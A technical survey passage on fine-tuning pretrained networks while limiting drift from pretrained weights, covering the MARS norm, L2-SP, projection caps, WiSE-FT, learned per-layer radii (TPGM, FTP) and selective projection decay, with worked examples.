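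The argument for the MARS norm comes from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The matrix for such a layer has separate rows for each position, and the filter's weights recur in all of them. Doubling the height and width of the image gives four times as many rows and doubles the Euclidean norm, even though the filter is the same. The MARS norm doesn't change, because each weight occurs at most once in a row.

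Gouk and colleagues prove a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Let D_j be the cap on the MARS distance of layer j, and let B_j be an upper limit on the MARS norm of that layer both before and after fine-tuning. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + K · (Σ_j D_j/B_j) · (Π_j 2B_j) / √m + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m))

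where K depends on the number of classes, the size and dimension of the inputs, and the steepness of the loss. Halving every cap halves the middle term, as does having four times as much data. The corresponding bound for Euclidean distance has extra factors that grow with image resolution.

The bound motivates caps but does not give a usable guarantee. The product includes a factor of 2 for every layer, and at 20 layers these factors alone multiply to more than a million, while the loss can never exceed 1. Gouk and colleagues computed the bounds for a small network trained from random weights on handwritten digits. The MARS version was tighter than the Euclidean one by orders of magnitude, but still too loose to guarantee any test accuracy or to help choose between models. The bound also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so even a tight version would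 not cover data from a different source.

### Scaling back under the MARS norm

A cap on the MARS distance limits the sum of the absolute values in each row of the deviation. Suppose the rows are (1, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) and the cap is 1.5. The sums are 3 and 1, so only the first row exceeds the cap. The table shows three ways to bring the matrix back within the cap.

| Operation | First row | Second row | Euclidean distance moved |
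|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the whole matrix | (0.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 1.17 |
| Scale row by row | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| Exact Euclidean projection | (0.25, −1.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.06 |

Scaling the whole matrix halves both rows, so all rows are pulled back even if only one has moved too far. Scaling row by row leaves the second row alone. The exact Euclidean projection instead subtracts the same amount from the size of each entry in an oversized row and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero. Gouk and colleagues scale row by row because the known algorithms for the exact projection are sequential and run poorly on graphics processors. This loses little, since the Euclidean projection has no special justification under Adam.

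Papers use the name "MARS-SP" for different methods. Gouk and colleagues use "SP" for penalties and "PGM" (projected gradient method) for caps, so their MARS-SP is a penalty and their projection is MARS-PGM. Tian and colleagues call the projection MARS-SP and define it by scaling the whole matrix. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) also uses MARS-SP for the projection, but scales each row separately. Its printed formula omits the maximum with 1, so taken literally it would stretch the second row above to (0.75, 0.75), moving it away from the pretrained weights. A poor score for "MARS-SP" in a later paper is therefore weak evidence about the penalty of that name.

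### Evidence that caps beat penalties

Gouk and colleagues took two networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to classify aircraft, butterflies, flowers, pets, faces of public figures, textures and the objects in Caltech 256. They left out Stanford Dogs and a common dataset of birds because both overlap with ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-101, averaged over five runs, on aircraft and across all seven datasets.

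| Method | Distance | Form | Aircraft | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | | | 51.8 | 71.4 |
| L2-SP | Euclidean | penalty | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| MARS-SP | MARS | penalty | 58.5 | 73.7 |
| ℓ²-PGM | Euclidean | cap | 69.6 | 79.8 |
| MARS-PGM | MARS | cap | 72.0 | 80.9 |

With either norm, caps did better than penalties. The MARS cap beat the Euclidean cap on five of the seven targets, but the MARS penalty was worse than L2-SP on all seven. The MARS penalty probably did worse because the gradient of the MARS norm involves only the row with the largest sum, so the penalty pulls back one row of each matrix at a time.

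Much of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, also fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on aircraft and flowers. Their vanilla fine-tuning reached 74.0% and 92.9%, higher than Gouk and colleagues got with any method on that network. This is probably partly because Li and Zhang trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting and leaves less of it for a cap to prevent. Gouk and colleagues mention such augmentation only for a separate comparison on dogs, birds and food, where MARS-PGM and L2-SP were within half a point of each other. They suspect that the differences there are small because of the overlap with ImageNet, but augmentation may also contribute.

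In Li and Zhang's own comparison on seven target datasets, the penalty did slightly better than the cap. L2-SP averaged 84.1%, the Euclidean cap 83.6% and vanilla fine-tuning 81.9%. Most of the penalty's lead came from Stanford Dogs, one of the targets that overlap with ImageNet. Without that dataset, the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other. So caps do not seem to be generally better than penalties.

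Distance limits can matter much more when some training labels are wrong, because fitting a wrong label requires the network to memorize it. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on indoor scenes after randomly changing 60% of the labels. A Euclidean cap raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.2%. With a vision transformer and 80% of the labels changed, regularization alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 63.0%.

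### One radius for many layers

Gouk and colleagues define a separate radius γ for each layer, but in their experiments they used one value for all the pretrained layers and another for the new head. They tuned these two values with an automated search that tried 20 combinations on validation data. On the pets dataset, a radius much smaller than the best one led to underfitting, and a much larger one led to overfitting. Accuracy fell only slightly with the larger radius, perhaps because training stopped before the weights had moved very far.

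A shared radius has different effects on layers of different sizes. If every weight moves by 0.001, the Euclidean deviation is 0.1 for a layer with 10,000 weights and 1 for a layer with a million. A cap of 0.5 would restrict the second layer but not the first. The MARS norm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since longer rows still have larger sums.

Layers also differ in how much they need to change. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on seven datasets and measured how far each layer moved relative to the size of its pretrained weights. The upper layers, whose features are more specific to the task, moved much further than the lower ones. When Li and Zhang applied the same cap to every layer, it constrained only the upper layers, so the lower ones were in effect unregularized.

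Their remedy is a cap that is looser for higher layers. Layer i gets a radius of D·sⁱ⁻¹, where D is the radius of the lowest layer and s is a growth factor. In practice, they gave the four blocks of a ResNet radii of D, Ds, Ds² and Ds³. With D = 1 and s = 2, the radii are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Searching over D and s is no harder than searching over the two radii of Gouk and colleagues.

With these caps, Li and Zhang's full method averaged 84.9% on the seven targets, 1.3 points more than the uniform cap. But the method also gives less weight to examples with a high loss and corrects labels that the network confidently rejects, so the layer caps may account for only part of the gain. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the MARS norm made little difference, which is another reason to doubt that the choice of norm matters much in general.

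An increasing schedule also assumes that the upper layers always need more freedom. Gouk and colleagues suggest that the opposite may hold when a network pretrained on photographs has to recognize the same classes in paintings. The textures and edges are new but the classes are not, so it could make sense to let the early layers move further.

A radius that works well for one network may be wrong for another. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks on the photographs in DomainNet, one from CLIP and the other pretrained on ImageNet without labels by a method called MoCo-v3. Of the MARS radii they tried, the best was 64 for the CLIP network and 16 for the other, although the architecture and the new task were the same. Finding a separate radius for every layer by trial and error is impractical. A CLIP vision transformer of the size they used has 154 groups of weights, so even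 two candidate values for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Later methods therefore learn the radii during training.

### WiSE-FT: scaling back once, after training

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, leave fine-tuning unrestricted and scale back the deviation at the end. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the pretrained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ1 with a mixing ratio r between 0 and 1:

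θ = (1 − r)θ0 + rθ1 = θ0 + r(θ1 − θ0)

The second form shows that this is a Euclidean projection with a radius of r times the final deviation. WiSE-FT applies it once, with the same ratio for every layer. If two layers have moved by 5 and 1, a ratio of 0.5 reduces these distances to 2.5 and 0.5, whereas a shared radius of 2 reduces the first to 2 and leaves the second at 1. WiSE-FT therefore preserves the relative movement of the layers, while a shared radius restricts only the layers that have moved farther than that radius.

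Trying another ratio requires no further training, whereas trying another projection radius normally requires a new run. The best ratio for shifted data is still hard to identify. Wortsman and colleagues could not tell from accuracy on the fine-tuning task which training settings, such as the learning rate, gave the most robust network, and the same problem could affect the choice of ratio. Without other information, they recommend 0.5, because it was close to the best value across a range of experiments.

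Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually fails, even if both networks are good. For example, suppose one network computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Its hidden weights are (1, −1), and so are its output weights. A second network has the same two hidden units in the opposite order, so both sets of weights are (−1, 1) and its output is also x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

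WiSE-FT therefore needs linear connectivity, meaning accuracy stays high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Starting fine-tuning from θ0 makes this more likely, since fine-tuning has no particular tendency to reorder the hidden units, but doesn't guarantee it. Wortsman and colleagues found linear connectivity in CLIP vision transformers, and Tian and colleagues confirmed it for CLIP ViT-B. But when Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 on DomainNet, accuracy dropped sharply between the two endpoints, so good zero-shot accuracy before fine-tuning isn't enough for WiSE-FT to work.

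The best ratio also depends on how the network is fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a ratio near 0.5 was no longer close to the best after CLIP was trained on masked images with its method. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have left the low-loss region that normally contains both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

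Weights can also be averaged between endpoints other than the pretrained and final weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late checkpoint from fine-tuning language models such as Gemma-2-2B on reasoning problems, to combine the early checkpoint's varied answers with the late one's higher accuracy on a single attempt. This pulls the late weights toward a network that has already learned part of the new task, so the average may lie further from θ0 than an ordinary WiSE-FT network would.

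## Learning a separate cap for each layer: TPGM and FTP

Trying every combination of radii is impractical, and smarter searches have not scaled well. In their paper on the trainable projected gradient method (TPGM), Tian and colleagues cite an evolutionary search for layer-wise learning rates that had been applied only to a six-layer network and a ResNet-12, both far smaller than CLIP's vision transformers. TPGM and its successor, fast trainable projection (FTP), instead learn each radius by gradient descent, much as a network learns its weights.

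### Two nested problems

The radii cannot simply minimize the training loss. A larger radius gives the weights more room, so it can never raise the lowest training loss within their reach. Minimizing that loss would favour radii so large that they had no effect. TPGM therefore learns the radii from validation data, which are held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Tian and colleagues write this as one minimization inside another, a structure known as bi-level optimization:

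minimize L_val(θ(γ)) over the radii γ, where θ(γ) minimizes L_train(θ) subject to ‖θ_l − θ0_l‖ ≤ γ_l for every layer l

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and both pretrained values are zero. The training loss is (a − 3)² + (b − 1)² and the validation loss is (a − 3)² + b². Moving a to 3 lowers both losses, while moving b to 1 lowers only the training loss. With separate radii of 3 for a and 0 for b, the validation loss is 0. With a shared radius, the lowest possible validation loss is 1, because any radius large enough for a to reach 3 also lets b reach 1.

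Solving the nested problem exactly would require a complete training run for every new set of radii. TPGM instead alternates between improving the weights a little and improving the radii a little.

### How TPGM updates the weights and radii

Every radius starts close to zero, so the pretrained layers begin training with almost no freedom. A round of TPGM then has three steps:

1. The optimizer takes an ordinary step on a batch of training data, which gives provisional weights θ̂.
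2. TPGM freezes θ̂ and updates the radii. It projects θ̂ using the current radii, computes the loss of the projected network on validation data, and changes each radius slightly to lower that loss. It can repeat this several times.
3. TPGM projects θ̂ again, using the new radii.

The pseudocode in the TPGM paper then adds the next training step to the unprojected weights. According to the later FTP paper, training continues from the projected weights, as in ordinary projected gradient descent.

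The validation loss depends on the radii through the projection. If a layer's deviation Δ = θ̂ − θ0 has a length D greater than γ, the projected weights are θ̃ = θ0 + γΔ/D. Raising γ moves them outward along Δ/D, the unit vector that points from the pretrained weights toward the provisional ones. By the chain rule, the derivative for the radius is

∂L_val/∂γ = ∇L_val(θ̃) · Δ/D

For example, if the deviation is (3, 4) and the radius is 2, Δ/D is (0.6, 0.8). If the validation gradient at the projected weights is (−1, 0.5), the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the radius is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. Increasing the radius would therefore lower the validation loss, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 2.02.

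The radius update can therefore use validation data to lengthen or shorten a layer's deviation, but not to change its direction. Tian and colleagues freeze the weights during this update to avoid contaminating the validation data. Those data still influence the weights, but only through one number per layer, so the model can memorize little about individual examples.

If the deviation is shorter than the radius γ, the projection has no effect and the derivative is zero. The radius then stays the same until the deviation reaches it again.

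According to *Trainable Projected Gradient Method (TPGM)*, the paper's public code by the GitHub user PotatoTian, TPGM updates the radii at every iteration for ResNets but only once, at the end of fine-tuning, for vision transformers. Tian and colleagues found the single update sufficient for a CLIP transformer.

When TPGM is applied only at the end of fine-tuning, it amounts to WiSE-FT with a separate mixing ratio for each layer. A layer that has moved by 5 and receives a radius of 1 keeps a fifth of its deviation, while another layer may keep its full deviation. TPGM learns these ratios from validation data without retraining the weights. Like WiSE-FT, it relies on the partly restored networks working well, but these networks need not lie on the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

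TPGM sometimes underfits, which Tian and colleagues attribute to its iterative nature. When a radius is too small, the projection removes useful changes to the weights, and it may do so again at the next iteration. They observed underfitting in only one setting and corrected it with total variation smoothing. Total variation is normally the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, so penalizing it evens out radii that are much smaller than their neighbours.

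### The theorem behind TPGM

Tian and colleagues support the two-level approach with a theorem about linear models. The true labels are y = θ*ᵀx, where x has d coordinates, and there are n < d training examples, so many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Projection moves one such vector θ to θ̃ = θ0 + r(θ − θ0), keeping a fraction r of its deviation from the pretrained weights θ0. Setting r = 0 restores the pretrained weights, and r = 1 leaves θ unchanged.

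Any input x is the sum of a part p in the span of the training inputs and a part q perpendicular to all of them. With ε = ‖θ0 − θ*‖ for the distance between the pretrained and true weights, the theorem gives an upper bound on the average absolute error:

E|θ̃ᵀx − y| ≤ (1 − r)·ε·E‖p‖ + (ε + r‖θ − θ0‖)·E‖q‖

Within the span, the fine-tuned weights equal the true weights, so moving back toward the pretrained weights restores part of the pretrained error. Outside the span, the training data contain no information about the true weights, so the bound includes the full pretrained error plus the most that moving from θ0 to θ could add.

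Tian and colleagues conclude that projection should be stronger when the pretrained weights are better, meaning ε is smaller. Lower layers tend to learn more general features, so their ε is probably smaller, which would explain why they receive smaller radii. The abstract calls bi-level optimization "the key" to learning different constraints for each layer. But the theorem covers only a model with one layer and one ratio, and the discussion after it describes this account more cautiously, as one explanation and a hypothesis.

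The bound also gives little guidance on how strong the projection should be. It is linear in r, with slope ‖θ − θ0‖E‖q‖ − εE‖p‖. Unless the slope is zero, the bound is lowest at either r = 0 or r = 1, never at a point between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

### Testing the theorem on gradient descent

The theorem allows θ to be any weight vector that fits the training data, including one with large, useless movements outside the span. Plain gradient descent doesn't produce such movements. As in the account of feature distortion, every step is a combination of training inputs, so θ − θ0 lies in their span and (θ − θ0)ᵀq is zero. The error of the projected model is exactly

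θ̃ᵀx − y = (1 − r)(θ0 − θ*)ᵀp + (θ0 − θ*)ᵀq

The ratio r now appears only in the first term. Suppose the labels have no noise and new inputs are isotropic, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The average squared error is then

(1 − r)²S² + R²

where S and R are the lengths of the parts of θ0 − θ* inside and outside the span. This is lowest at r = 1, so no projection is best, however good the pretrained weights are.

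For example, take pretrained weights of (1, 1, 1), true weights of (2, 1, 1), and training inputs that all lie on the first axis. Gradient descent reaches the true weights. With Gaussian inputs, the bound is about 2.51 without projection and 2.05 with the pretrained weights fully restored (r = 0), so minimizing it would discard the true weights. If the true weights were (11, 1, 1) instead, both values would be ten times as large, and the bound would still be lower at r = 0. For gradient descent, then, the size of ε alone doesn't determine which ratio minimizes the bound.

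Projection becomes useful when the training labels contain noise. Fitting noisy labels exactly adds a random error to the weights within the span. If this error has mean zero and an average squared length of N², the average squared error becomes

(1 − r)²S² + r²N² + R²

and the best ratio is r = S²/(S² + N²). The table leaves out R², which projection cannot change.

| S² | N² | Best ratio | Error at best ratio | Error without projection | Error with pretrained weights |
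|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Projection should now be stronger when the pretrained weights are better, as Tian and colleagues conclude. This is because the fine-tuned weights contain noise, and less of their movement away from the pretrained values is useful when those values were already good.

Projection can also help because of the optimizer. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the span of the training inputs. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1), the pretrained weights are (0, 0), and the true weights are (1, 0.5). Gradient descent moves along (2, 1) and reaches the true weights. Adam moves both weights equally and fits the example at about (0.83, 0.83). Scaling this deviation from the pretrained weights to 90% of its length gives a lower average squared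 error on isotropic inputs than any other scaling.

Movement outside the span can sometimes help, though. If the true weights were (1, 1), Adam would reach them but gradient descent would not. Ordinary weight decay can also move the weights outside the span, since it pulls them toward zero regardless of the training inputs.

### Can ID validation data improve OOD accuracy?

On DomainNet, TPGM learns its radii from photographs and never uses the sketches and paintings that serve as the OOD test. Tian and colleagues argue that radii learned on separately sampled data will balance fitting the training data against generalizing to new data. They expect this balance to favour staying close to the pretrained weights when those weights are already good.

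This argument has a gap because the theorem's expected error covers the entire data space, while the validation photographs come only from the same part of it as the training photographs. In the FTP paper, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that validation on held-out training data doesn't constrain a fine-tuned network's robustness.

A linear model with two weights shows how ID validation can fail. The true weights are (2, 1), the pretrained weights are (1, 2), and every photograph has a second coordinate of zero. For a shifted input of (1, 1), the pretrained model gives the correct output of 3 because its weight errors cancel. Gradient descent on the photographs changes the weights to (2, 2), which gives the correct output for every photograph but 4 for the shifted input. The validation loss is already zero without any projection, so learning a radius from it would not restore the correct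 output.

ID validation is more likely to help when fine-tuning fits noise or quirks of particular training examples. The resulting weight changes don't improve accuracy on other photographs, so TPGM can remove them. If those changes also damage features useful for sketches, removing them raises OOD accuracy too.

The small starting radii may help too. If moving a layer doesn't change the validation loss, its radius receives no gradient and stays small. TPGM can therefore keep that layer near its pretrained weights, even though many larger radii might solve the two-level problem equally well.

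### FTP: reusing the training gradient

TPGM computes extra gradients on validation data whenever it updates the radii. FTP avoids these computations by using the gradient of each training batch twice, once for the weights and once for the radii.

At the start of step t, the weights W_{t−1} come from projecting the previous provisional weights Ŵ_{t−1} with the radius γ_{t−1}. Step t computes the gradient at W_{t−1} on a new batch, as in ordinary training. Since W_{t−1} depends on γ_{t−1}, the same gradient determines how changing that radius would affect the loss on the new batch.

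FTP measures deviation with the MARS norm and applies the same radius to every row of a layer's matrix. Its gradient for the radius is

∇γ = Σ_i g_i · (ŵ_i − w0_i) / ‖ŵ_i − w0_i‖₁

where g_i is the current gradient for row i, ŵ_i is that row of Ŵ_{t−1}, w0_i is its pretrained value, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This is the derivative from TPGM with a different norm and a sum over rows. A negative value means that a larger radius would have reduced the loss on the new batch, so FTP raises the radius.

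Take a layer with one row, pretrained weights of zero, and a radius of 2. The previous step gave provisional weights of (3, −1), whose absolute values sum to 4, so projection halved them to (1.5, −0.5). The next step proceeds as follows:

1. The gradient on the new batch is (−0.4, 0.4). An SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives provisional weights of (1.54, −0.54).
2. The gradient for the radius is (−0.4)(0.75) + (0.4)(−0.25) = −0.4. It is negative, so FTP raises the radius, say to 2.01.
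3. The absolute values of the provisional weights sum to 2.08, which exceeds the new radius. Projection scales the weights to about (1.49, −0.52).

FTP starts each radius at 10⁻⁸ and adjusts it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. If the gradient for a radius keeps the same sign and size, each step changes the radius by about 0.01, so the radius takes about 100 steps to reach 1.

Projection rescales each row of the deviation, ŵ_i − w0_i, without changing its direction. FTP can therefore compute the gradient for the radius from the current weights and a copy of the pretrained weights, as long as the radius is above zero. L2-SP also needs that copy. The only other values FTP has to store are the radii and Adam's running averages for them, which amount to a few numbers per layer.

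FTP saves time by using an approximation. It computes the new radius from its effect on the old weights W_{t−1}, but applies it to the new provisional weights Ŵ_t. An exact procedure would project the old weights with the new radius and recompute the training gradient. Tian and colleagues argue that the approximation makes little difference because Adam's running average, with a momentum of 0.9, keeps the radii from changing abruptly.

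### When a row is already inside the cap

The main projection formula in the FTP paper, including the conference version, omits the condition that leaves a row unchanged when it is inside the cap. A later formula and the appendix derivation both include the factor min(1, γ/‖ŵ_i − w0_i‖₁), which leaves such rows unchanged, so the omission is probably a simplification in the main text.

The condition also affects how the radius is learned. A small change in γ has no effect on a row inside the cap, so the true derivative for that row is zero, but the printed gradient formula sums contributions from all rows. If the implementation does the same, a radius that no longer restricts the layer can keep growing, or shrink until it restricts the layer again. Under TPGM with the full projection formula, that radius would stay the same.

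### Training batches in place of validation data

Tian and colleagues argue that FTP can learn meaningful radii because it applies a radius to weights updated on one batch, then uses the next batch to test whether a different radius would have been better.

During the first pass through the data, each batch is new to the network and can serve as validation data. After that, the network has already trained on every image. The DomainNet experiments made 50 passes through the full training set, or 150 passes through a tenth of it, so nearly all the radius updates used images it had already trained on. If the network has memorized an image, moving further from the pretrained weights may reduce the loss on that image without improving accuracy on new ones.

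FTP should therefore be worse than TPGM at detecting overfitting, yet its OOD accuracy was about the same or higher in Tian and colleagues' comparisons. This is evidence against their earlier hypothesis that separately sampled data are essential. The small starting radii, the slow updates, or projection itself may account for more of the benefit than the validation data do. Testing this would require a version of FTP that differs only in using held-out batches to set the radii.

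### Learning an optimizer's settings by gradient

FTP belongs to a wider class of methods called hyper-optimizers, which use gradients to learn settings that people normally choose by hand. The learning rate η is the simplest example. After an SGD step, the new weights are θ_{t−1} = θ_{t−2} − ηg_{t−1}, where g_{t−1} is the gradient at θ_{t−2}. If g_t is the gradient at the new weights, the derivative of the loss with respect to η is −g_t · g_{t−1}. A gradient step on the learning rate itself is therefore

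η ← η + ζ(g_t · g_{t−1})

where ζ is a second, smaller learning rate. With ζ = 0.001 and successive gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and η rises from 0.010 to 0.013. If the second gradient were (−1, 0.5), the inner product would be −1.5 and η would fall to 0.0085. The learning rate grows when successive gradients point in similar directions and shrinks when they oppose each other.

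FTP follows almost the same rule at the start of training. After a first step of plain SGD, a layer's deviation is −ηg_1, and the next gradient for its radius is −Σ_i g_{2,i} · g_{1,i}/‖g_{1,i}‖₁. The radius grows if the gradients from the first two batches have a positive dot product in every row. Later, FTP compares the current gradient with the layer's accumulated movement over many steps, not just with the last gradient.

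A hyper-optimizer normally replaces one setting with another that needs less tuning. For the learning rate, it replaces η with ζ. FTP replaces the separate radius for each layer with a single factor, κ, and a learning rate for the radii. Tian and colleagues fix that learning rate at 0.01.

### The annealing factor

Learned radii can be too small, as the underfitting with TPGM shows. FTP counters this with κ, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies a radius's gradient by κ when the gradient is positive, which would shrink the radius, and leaves negative gradients unchanged. κ has no effect at 1, and at 0 the radii can grow but never shrink.

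Between these extremes, κ matters mainly when positive and negative gradients alternate, because Adam largely cancels any constant factor in its gradients. If every gradient for a radius were positive, halving them all would hardly slow the shrinkage. But suppose the gradients alternate between +1 and −1. At κ = 1 they average to zero, and the radius stays roughly constant. At κ = 0.5 they average to −0.25, and with Adam's scaling, the radius grows by about 0.003 per step.

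Tian and colleagues recommend starting with κ = 1 and lowering it only if the network underfits. They used κ = 1 for image classification and semantic segmentation. For two other tasks on PASCAL-Context, segmenting human body parts and estimating surface orientation, they used κ = 0, the weakest regularization that FTP offers. Even with κ = 0, the radii started near zero and had to grow, so they still limited the weights.

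The documentation for the public Fast Trainable Projection (FTP) code also recommends excluding layers without pretrained values, such as a new head, from the caps. A cap on such a layer would keep it near its random initial weights. In the ImageNet experiments, the head started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so Tian and colleagues capped it too.

FTP therefore reduces tuning but doesn't eliminate it. Tian and colleagues also searched over learning rates for each DomainNet experiment and chose a rate ten times higher when they used only a tenth of the data. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), which proposes a method based on the direction of gradients, argues that methods that limit the size of the deviation often require extensive tuning and can underfit.

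### The cost of learning the radii

Tian and colleagues report that FTP takes an average of 35% less time per training iteration than TPGM. The table gives seconds per iteration for three of their experiments. The PASCAL-Context experiment used Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

| Task and network | Vanilla | L2-SP | TPGM | FTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
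| DomainNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context segmentation, Swin-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

In the six experiments with timings, FTP took 34% to 37% less time per iteration than TPGM, but 17% to 46% more than vanilla fine-tuning. It was slower than L2-SP in all six. Training the MoCo-v3 network for 50 passes through about 111,000 photographs, in batches of 256, takes roughly 21,700 iterations. At the speeds in the table, that is about 2.1 hours with vanilla fine-tuning, 3.1 with FTP and 4.8 with TPGM.

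These savings apply when TPGM updates its radii throughout training. For the CLIP transformer, TPGM needs to update them only once, at the end, which avoids most of its extra computation. FTP still processes the radii at every step, so it may be slower than TPGM in this case, but Tian and colleagues give no timings for it.

### Which layers receive more freedom

Both methods learned smaller radii for lower layers and larger ones for higher layers. For FTP, Tian and colleagues plotted 174 radii in a ResNet-50 during fine-tuning on DomainNet photographs. The radii grew from near zero and then levelled off, and those of the lower layers generally stayed smaller throughout. This pattern fits the common view that lower layers compute more general features.

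Part of the pattern may reflect the sizes of the layers. In a standard ResNet-50, each output of the first convolutional layer depends on 147 weights, while each output of some convolutions near the top depends on 4,608. If every weight moves by the same amount, the MARS deviation is about 31 times larger in those upper layers. A raw radius therefore doesn't measure how far a layer has moved relative to its size. Li and Zhang measured movement relative to the size of the pretrained weights and found the same ordering of layers, so layer size probably isn't the whole explanation.

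With only 10% of the DomainNet photographs, TPGM learned smaller radii throughout the network. Tighter caps are reasonable here, since overfitting is easier with less data. Shorter training may also have contributed. In the later FTP experiments, the runs with 10% of the data lasted about 6,500 iterations, compared with 21,700 for the full dataset. If the TPGM runs differed in the same way, the radii in the 10% runs had much less time to grow.

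Tian and colleagues also applied FTP to a lifelong-learning problem in which a vision transformer learns the 200 classes of ImageNet-R in ten groups of 20. After each group, they reset the radii and used the current weights as the new reference, so the radii limited movement from the weights learned on the previous group rather than from the pretrained weights. The learned radii became smaller for later groups, probably because the network had already adapted to paintings, cartoons and similar images and needed to change less to learn more classes in those styles.

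## Selective projection decay

L2-SP applies the same penalty to every layer at every step. Tian and colleagues (2024) argue that this uniformity is its main fault. A strong penalty keeps even the few layers that need to change from fitting the new data, while a weak one regularizes too little. Their alternative, selective projection decay (SPD), pulls a layer back toward its pretrained weights only at steps where following the gradient would undo some of the layer's progress so far.

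TPGM and FTP also treat layers differently, but they must learn and store a radius for each one. Kira (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness when Finetuning Foundation Models*, observed that a growing radius often has no effect because the weights stay inside it. The regularization comes mainly from radii that shrink. SPD therefore uses no radii and only determines whether to pull the weights back, and how far, for each layer at each step.

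Kira's observation may not cover the whole effect of FTP. When the annealing factor κ is 0, FTP's radii can only grow, but they still limit the weights. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* reports that FTP with κ = 0 underfitted badly when a network was trained to answer questions about photographs, with an ID accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 86.3% for vanilla fine-tuning.

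### One step of Adam with SPD

For each layer, a training step proceeds as follows:

1. Adam computes the gradient g at the current weights θ and takes its usual step, which gives provisional weights θ̂.
2. SPD computes the inner product g · (θ − θ0) of the gradient and the layer's deviation before the step.
3. If the product is positive, SPD removes part of the provisional deviation, and the new weights are θ̂ − λr(θ̂ − θ0). Otherwise, the layer keeps its provisional weights.

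Here λ is a strength the user chooses for the whole network, and r is the deviation ratio, which SPD computes from the layer's movement.

Suppose a layer has two weights that deviate from their pretrained values by (0.3, 0.1), and the gradient is (1, 0). The dot product of the deviation and the gradient is +0.3. Gradient descent would move the first weight back toward its pretrained value, so SPD applies its pull to the layer. If the gradient is (−1, 0) instead, the dot product is −0.3. Descent would then move the first weight further from its pretrained value, and SPD applies no pull.

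The decision whether to pull weights back toward θ0 is made for the whole layer. In this example, the second weight has a gradient of zero, but a pull would still shrink its deviation by the same fraction as the first weight's. If the gradient keeps pushing a layer in the same direction, the layer can move any distance from θ0 without being pulled back, whereas a fixed cap would limit that distance.

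Kira illustrates this with Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test function with four equally low minima. Adam with SPD converged to the minimum closer to the starting point.

### Deriving the test

The test comes from treating the strength of L2-SP as something to learn, as hyper-optimizers do with the learning rate. In its decoupled form, L2-SP with strength α and learning rate η gives the weights

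θ_t = θ̂_t − ηα(θ̂_t − θ0)

If g_{t+1} is the gradient of the next batch at θ_t, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂α = −η g_{t+1} · (θ̂_t − θ0)

This derivative has the opposite sign to the inner product, so gradient descent on α would strengthen the penalty when the product is positive and weaken it when the product is negative. SPD uses only the product's sign to switch the pull on or off. It also replaces θ̂_t with θ_t to avoid storing the provisional weights, which works because the two deviations point in the same direction as long as ηα is below 1.

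The product therefore measures how the loss on the current batch would change with a shorter deviation. In the example above, shortening the deviation by 1% would lower that loss by about 0.003.

Kira notes that FTP updates its radii using nearly the same quantity as selective projection decay. For a single Euclidean radius, the two quantities always have the same sign. FTP's formula divides each row's contribution by the size of that row's deviation, so the two quantities can have opposite signs when the contributions from a layer's rows differ in sign.

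This derivation supports a small change in α after each batch. It doesn't show that switching between no pull and a full pull is the best use of the sign, so the argument for SPD depends on experiments.

### The deviation ratio

L2-SP removes a fraction ηα of the deviation at each step, which makes α hard to choose. With a learning rate of 0.00002, removing a fifth of the deviation in one step would take an α of 10,000. SPD replaces the learning rate with a ratio based on the layer's own movement. If D is the length of the deviation before the Adam step and D̂ its length afterward, the ratio is

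r = max(0, D̂ − D)/D̂

If a step increases the deviation from 0.40 to 0.50, r is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. A strength of 1 removes a fifth of the deviation, returning it to 0.40. A strength of 2 removes two fifths, leaving 0.30, and a strength of 0.5 removes a tenth, leaving 0.45. In general, SPD subtracts λ times the step's growth, so the new length is D̂ − λ(D̂ − D).

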